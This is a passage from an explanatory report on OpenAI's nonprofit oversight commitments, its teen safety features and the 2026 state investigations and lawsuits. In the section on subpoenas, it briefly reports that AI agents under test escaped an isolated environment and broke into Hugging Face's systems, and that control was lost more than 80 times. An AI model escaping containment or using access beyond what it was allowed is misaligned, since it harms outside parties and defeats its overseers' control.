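- **The committee ordered a halt and the PBC released the model anyway.** This would be the easiest case. California would need the order, the release date and the contract.
- **The committee let the release go ahead for commercial reasons.** California would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that its members considered something other than the mission. There is also a difficulty in the drafting. In paragraph 8 OpenAI promised that the PBC's charter would contain the rule, and it does. California might therefore have to argue that the nonprofit's directors breached their own duties, which paragraph 5 restates, by ignoring the rule or failing to enforce it.
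- **The committee approved the model with a feeble safeguard.** California would be left with paragraph 12, and OpenAI could point to the safeguard as a measure that mitigates risk.

The memorandum also sets no penalties. In each case California would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, and would add consumer protection claims if it wanted money or a broader order.

### Whether the nonprofit can use its powers

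Critics of the restructuring mostly doubt that the people who hold these powers will use them against the business. When the transaction closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026. The October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card* counted two such directors out of eleven and concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

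The overlap matters most when the nonprofit has to overrule the PBC, because nine people would be overruling themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that if these directors were loyal mainly to the business, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the PBC's board would be "effectively meaningless". Other shareholders can also vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months, so a director who put the mission first could lose their seat. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to hurry, because it will receive additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition feared this might bias the committee's decisions about releases.

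ArcaMax reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, wrote to Bonta about the stakes that Altman, fellow director Adam D'Angelo and others held in Cerebras, a company that does business with OpenAI. The coalition called the stakes "evidence of self-dealing". A member of the coalition, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, urged Bonta to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI" before the company sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. The holdings bear on paragraph 15, which requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, because the PBC's board itself judges whether a director's outside interests are disqualifying. They don't show that anyone compromised on safety.

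All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The *OpenAI Report Card* slightly overstates the memorandum by treating proper staffing of the committee as a requirement. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board has the final say in a disagreement. If the committee has no staff, it could therefore be either because the nonprofit didn't ask for them or because the PBC refused to provide them.

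Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not reflect his view of the committee. It is still an odd description, because the nonprofit's main remaining power over the business concerns safety.

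Kolter's testimony at the same trial is the best evidence on the other side. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two formal delays are some evidence that it has, but Kolter did not say which models were delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether teenagers' safety was a factor.

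The critics also valued much of what the two offices had won. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control and, with it, nearly all of the two states' oversight. Not For Private Gain still thought the final restructuring was contrary to the mission but called it "a substantial improvement". It singled out the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release. It also suggested that the states might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, since they now had specific terms to check and regular meetings for doing so.

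Both attorneys general responded to the doubts by promising to enforce the terms. Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The supervision that followed is hard to judge because nothing is public about how often the meetings happen or what they cover.

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "partially compliant" on teen safety. It credited the company with several protective steps but noted that experts, and Florida's attorney general in a lawsuit, considered them inadequate. Adequacy is a fair test of OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI did not promise in paragraph 12 that its measures would be adequate. The coalition recorded no attempt by California or Delaware to enforce that paragraph.

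### The subpoenas and California's lawsuit

The two offices used their powers in 2026 over a different danger, the security of OpenAI's models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more details about the models' security and the risks they pose.

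On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI disregarded warnings, supervised its experiments too loosely and deceived the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of them.

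Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The article mentions no claim for breach of the memorandum and no harm to minors. Paragraph 24 names the San Francisco court where he sued, but that would be an obvious place to sue OpenAI anyway, because its headquarters are in the city.

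The facts would have fitted the agreements well, because paragraphs 8 to 11 cover safety decisions such as how to test a dangerous model and whether to continue after a warning. Not For Private Gain made this argument two months before the suit and asked whether the committee had known about earlier escapes.

Bonta probably chose consumer law for practical reasons. He can seek $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, the surrender of profits and binding orders, without having to prove what any director was thinking. He is also seeking penalties from the charity whose assets he supervises, which makes the nonprofit answerable for the business it controls. Paragraphs 23 and 28 left him free to sue this way and to bring a claim under the memorandum later.

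OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

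*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's office had served its own investigative subpoena after the attack. A subpoena gathers evidence and doesn't commit Jennings to a legal theory, so the investigation could still lead to a claim under the Delaware statement, charity law or consumer law. Like Bonta's, the investigation began with a security failure rather than harm to a child.

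## OpenAI's protections for teenagers and the 2026 lawsuits over them

OpenAI had already promised parental controls when Jennings and Bonta wrote to its board on 5 September 2025. Age prediction, software that estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, came later. In 2026 ten states sued OpenAI over harm to young people, and neither California nor Delaware was among them.

### Before and after the letter

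On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it would "soon" introduce parental controls. It also admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI also admitted that the software that scores content for danger sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

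A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would release the controls within a month and described most of their features, including alerts to parents. It also planned to send some conversations with distressed users to different models. The two attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers that week, so their private pressure may have shaped the details.

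On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would also predict users' ages, let parents block ChatGPT at certain hours, and, in a rare emergency, might call the police if it could not reach a parent. The timing suggests OpenAI may have been responding to the letter, but it was also defending the Raine suit, and it thanked experts, advocates and policymakers without saying who had asked for what. When it released the controls on 29 September, it named both attorneys general among those who had helped inform its approach.

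Bonta praised OpenAI six days before that release and four months before age prediction. He told Bloomberg that the company was working quickly and had "put some of their top people in a room with us", according to Insurance Journal.

| Measure | First announced | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, with alerts | 26 August 2025 (alerts: 2 September) | 29 September 2025 |
| Routing of distressed conversations | 2 September 2025 | By 27 October 2025 |
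| Hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT | 16 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 | From 20 January 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | Gradually from August 2026 |
| Alerts about eating disorders | 18 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |

### How the protections work

OpenAI explained in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts it. The teenager must be at least 13 and can end the link, though OpenAI then tells the parent. Linking turns on stricter content rules that reduce graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can switch these rules off.

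The parent can also set Quiet Hours, turn off voice, image generation and memory, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. The options OpenAI listed do not include reading the conversations. Memory is one of the features the Raines blame for their son's death, and it stays on unless somebody turns it off.

Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. It shares only what it thinks the parent needs to protect the child. In the Raine case, the parents allege that software flagged hundreds of messages and nothing happened. An alert might have reached them, but only if they had linked their account to Adam's.

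ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's tests suggested that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently, so it decided to use them when it detected acute distress, whichever model the person had picked. This routing does not depend on a parent and covers adults as well as teenagers. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that adults could name someone for it to notify if software and trained reviewers detected a serious concern. Of all OpenAI's changes, these two come closest to addressing a case like Stein-Erik Soelberg's.

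Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers who give a false age or none. The software bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how use changes over time and what age the person gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when the prediction is uncertain. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

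OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate adults from teenagers. On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" from December. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed the day before, replied that minors easily get around age checks. OpenAI missed the December date, and in late January 2026 *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, still described the company as preparing to allow adult content. OpenAI did not mention the plan when it announced its new teenage version that August. If the plan goes ahead, teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults will have access to that content.

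OpenAI combined and extended these measures in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT for Teens is a set of rules and features, not a separate model, and it applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's updated rules for these users bar ChatGPT from romantic talk, from fostering emotional dependence and from suggesting that it is conscious or feels anything. OpenAI also added eating disorder alerts and Study Hours, during which ChatGPT starts by guiding students through homework instead of giving them the answers.

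### Whether they work

OpenAI published its main figures on distress on 27 October 2025, the day it signed the California memorandum. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 700 million weekly users, that is over a million people. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap.

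In the same post, OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards had dropped by 65% in real use. Clinicians who compared 630 replies in difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard cases, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, where it had admitted its safeguards were weak.

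The clinicians' comparison is the most persuasive of these results because it did not rely only on OpenAI's software to grade the answers, though the clinicians agreed with one another just 71% to 77% of the time. Outsiders cannot use the 65% figure to work out how many replies still fail, because OpenAI did not say how often replies failed before. OpenAI also gave no separate results for teenagers.

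Common Sense Media (2025), an advocacy group that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, after OpenAI released the parental controls. The next month, it reported that in tests with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, ChatGPT and three rivals handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but often failed to recognize other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025).

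The group's Youth AI Safety Institute ran a much larger test and published the results as *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October 2026. Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers then sent these prompts from accounts that listed an age of 13 and were linked to a parent.

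| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in replies naming a hotline is less likely to be chance, and most of it came from prompts about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm, down from 88%. The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between July and September, so the new settings for teenagers may not have caused these falls.

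ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or take part in sexual role-play, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound. If the Institute's results are typical, the more common failure in 2026 is that ChatGPT replies sensibly but does not get the teenager to anyone who can help, which is milder than what the Raines allege.

#### The dispute over alerts

The Institute's most alarming result was that no parent account received an alert in tests of more than a dozen accounts with no history. Testers linked each account to a parent and then talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. In separate testing that lasted weeks, the Institute received four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing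 on those topics.

The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any single conversation is. OpenAI instead said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that "the bulk" of the testing might have finished too early. The Institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for more, but it did not say how many of each.

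The lack of alerts from accounts that had been linked long enough still counts against OpenAI. But the test can't show why those accounts produced none, because the accounts that did produce alerts had longer histories and had also been linked for longer. A better test would link new accounts a day before starting any conversations. The three-hour delay is itself a problem, because a worried parent might set up the controls on the same evening a child is in danger. OpenAI's help pages mentioned the delay only after the Institute's review.

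#### Age prediction and use by parents

To test age prediction, the Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and locker combinations, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responded that it designed the software to weigh several signals instead of taking a user's word about age, and that the software can take up to two weeks to decide. Meanwhile, the user gets some added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test is therefore too short to show that the software fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old who states their age can spend at least a week without the full protections.

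OpenAI gave no error rate when it introduced age prediction. Judging the system takes two: the share of teenagers it misses and the share of adults it mistakes for teenagers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software recognizes 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teenage version and leave 10 teenagers in the adult one. The 45 adults can correct the mistake by sending a selfie, but the 10 teenagers have little reason to correct theirs, and OpenAI could catch more of them only by inconveniencing more adults.

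There is also no good figure for how many families use parental controls. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no number. The number matters because alerts do nothing for a teenager whose parent has not linked an account. If one family in ten had linked accounts, even perfect alerts would miss nine teenagers in ten. The Institute found no published safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check OpenAI's claims.

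Some of the other controls are easy to get around. A teenager can leave Study Hours by deleting a short tag from a message, which OpenAI told Fried was intentional, and can avoid Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI disputed the hotline results, telling Fried that in its larger data set, under-18 users saw more hotline information over the period. That increase could reflect better referrals or more conversations that called for one.

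Common Sense Media is not neutral. It receives money from OpenAI and advised the company on parental controls, but it also sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

### California's chatbot laws

Bonta had wanted the legislature to set firmer rules, and a week after the letter he endorsed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. He said the state could not wait for companies "to prioritize children's well-being over their profits" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Technology companies objected that the bill was broad enough to take useful tools such as AI tutors away from children, Newsday reported, and Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He signed a milder law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires chatbot companies to watch for signs of suicidal thinking and respond,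 for example by referring users to help (CalMatters, 2025). Companies must also remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt children to take breaks, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. In September 2026 Newsom signed further bills, which included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

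### From demands to lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of knowingly releasing an unsafe product. In September he asked the state court to stop the company from advancing its most powerful models without outside oversight, according to *Multiple states sue OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving parents* (Wheatley, 2026). That request goes far beyond protections for teenagers.

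Later in June, news broke that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. New York served a subpoena for records on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, internal policies, and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI replied that it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively", according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The December 2025 letter also had 42 signatories, including Jennings but not Bonta. The two groups may not include the same states, so the matching number doesn't show whether Jennings or Bonta is part of the investigation.

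Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT harmed children and that OpenAI deceived thousands of parents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged violence, coached people to kill themselves and posed as a friend. Each state sued in its own courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same features.

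#### Oregon's case

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI on 17 November in Multnomah County Circuit Court under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. His office alleges that OpenAI willfully misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. He acknowledged that no incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

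Much of the complaint concerns the protections OpenAI added after the Raine suit. Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm a parent's consent, that teenagers can easily get around the protections, and that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The state cites the Institute's tests, as Megaw (2026) reported in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*. Those tests support a narrower claim about alerts, because the Institute received two alerts from the new version.

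Oregon wants three kinds of remedy:

- at least $2.035 billion in damages
- a separate civil penalty for each willful violation
- an order requiring stronger age checks, clearer warnings, and parental controls and alerts that work as promised

The damages claim will be hard to prove. Oregon says ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in the state, so the minimum claimed comes to between $2,000 and $10,000 per user, including adults and teenagers who came to no harm.

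The case for an order looks stronger. In September 2025, Jennings and Bonta had no standard for deciding when ChatGPT was safe enough. A state suing over misrepresentation can largely avoid that question by comparing the product with what OpenAI told parents about it, and each new protection OpenAI advertises adds another claim to check.

OpenAI hedged those promises. When it launched parental controls, it warned that the safeguards were "not foolproof", and it described alerts as covering "limited high-risk situations". A court would have to decide how an ordinary parent would understand the announcements as a whole. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the October suits by saying that ChatGPT has protections for young users that "many other AI products lack" and that no system can be perfect. The comparison with other products might help OpenAI against a claim that ChatGPT is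 defective, but it has little bearing on whether the company described ChatGPT accurately.

The lawsuits may also produce the missing evidence. OpenAI should have records of how many parents have linked accounts, how many alerts it has sent and how quickly, and how often its age prediction is wrong. Oregon can demand those records before trial, and New York's subpoena may already cover some of them.

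In early December 2026, less than two months had passed since the October suits were filed, and less than three weeks since Oregon sued. Bonta had sued OpenAI by then, but over the security of its models.
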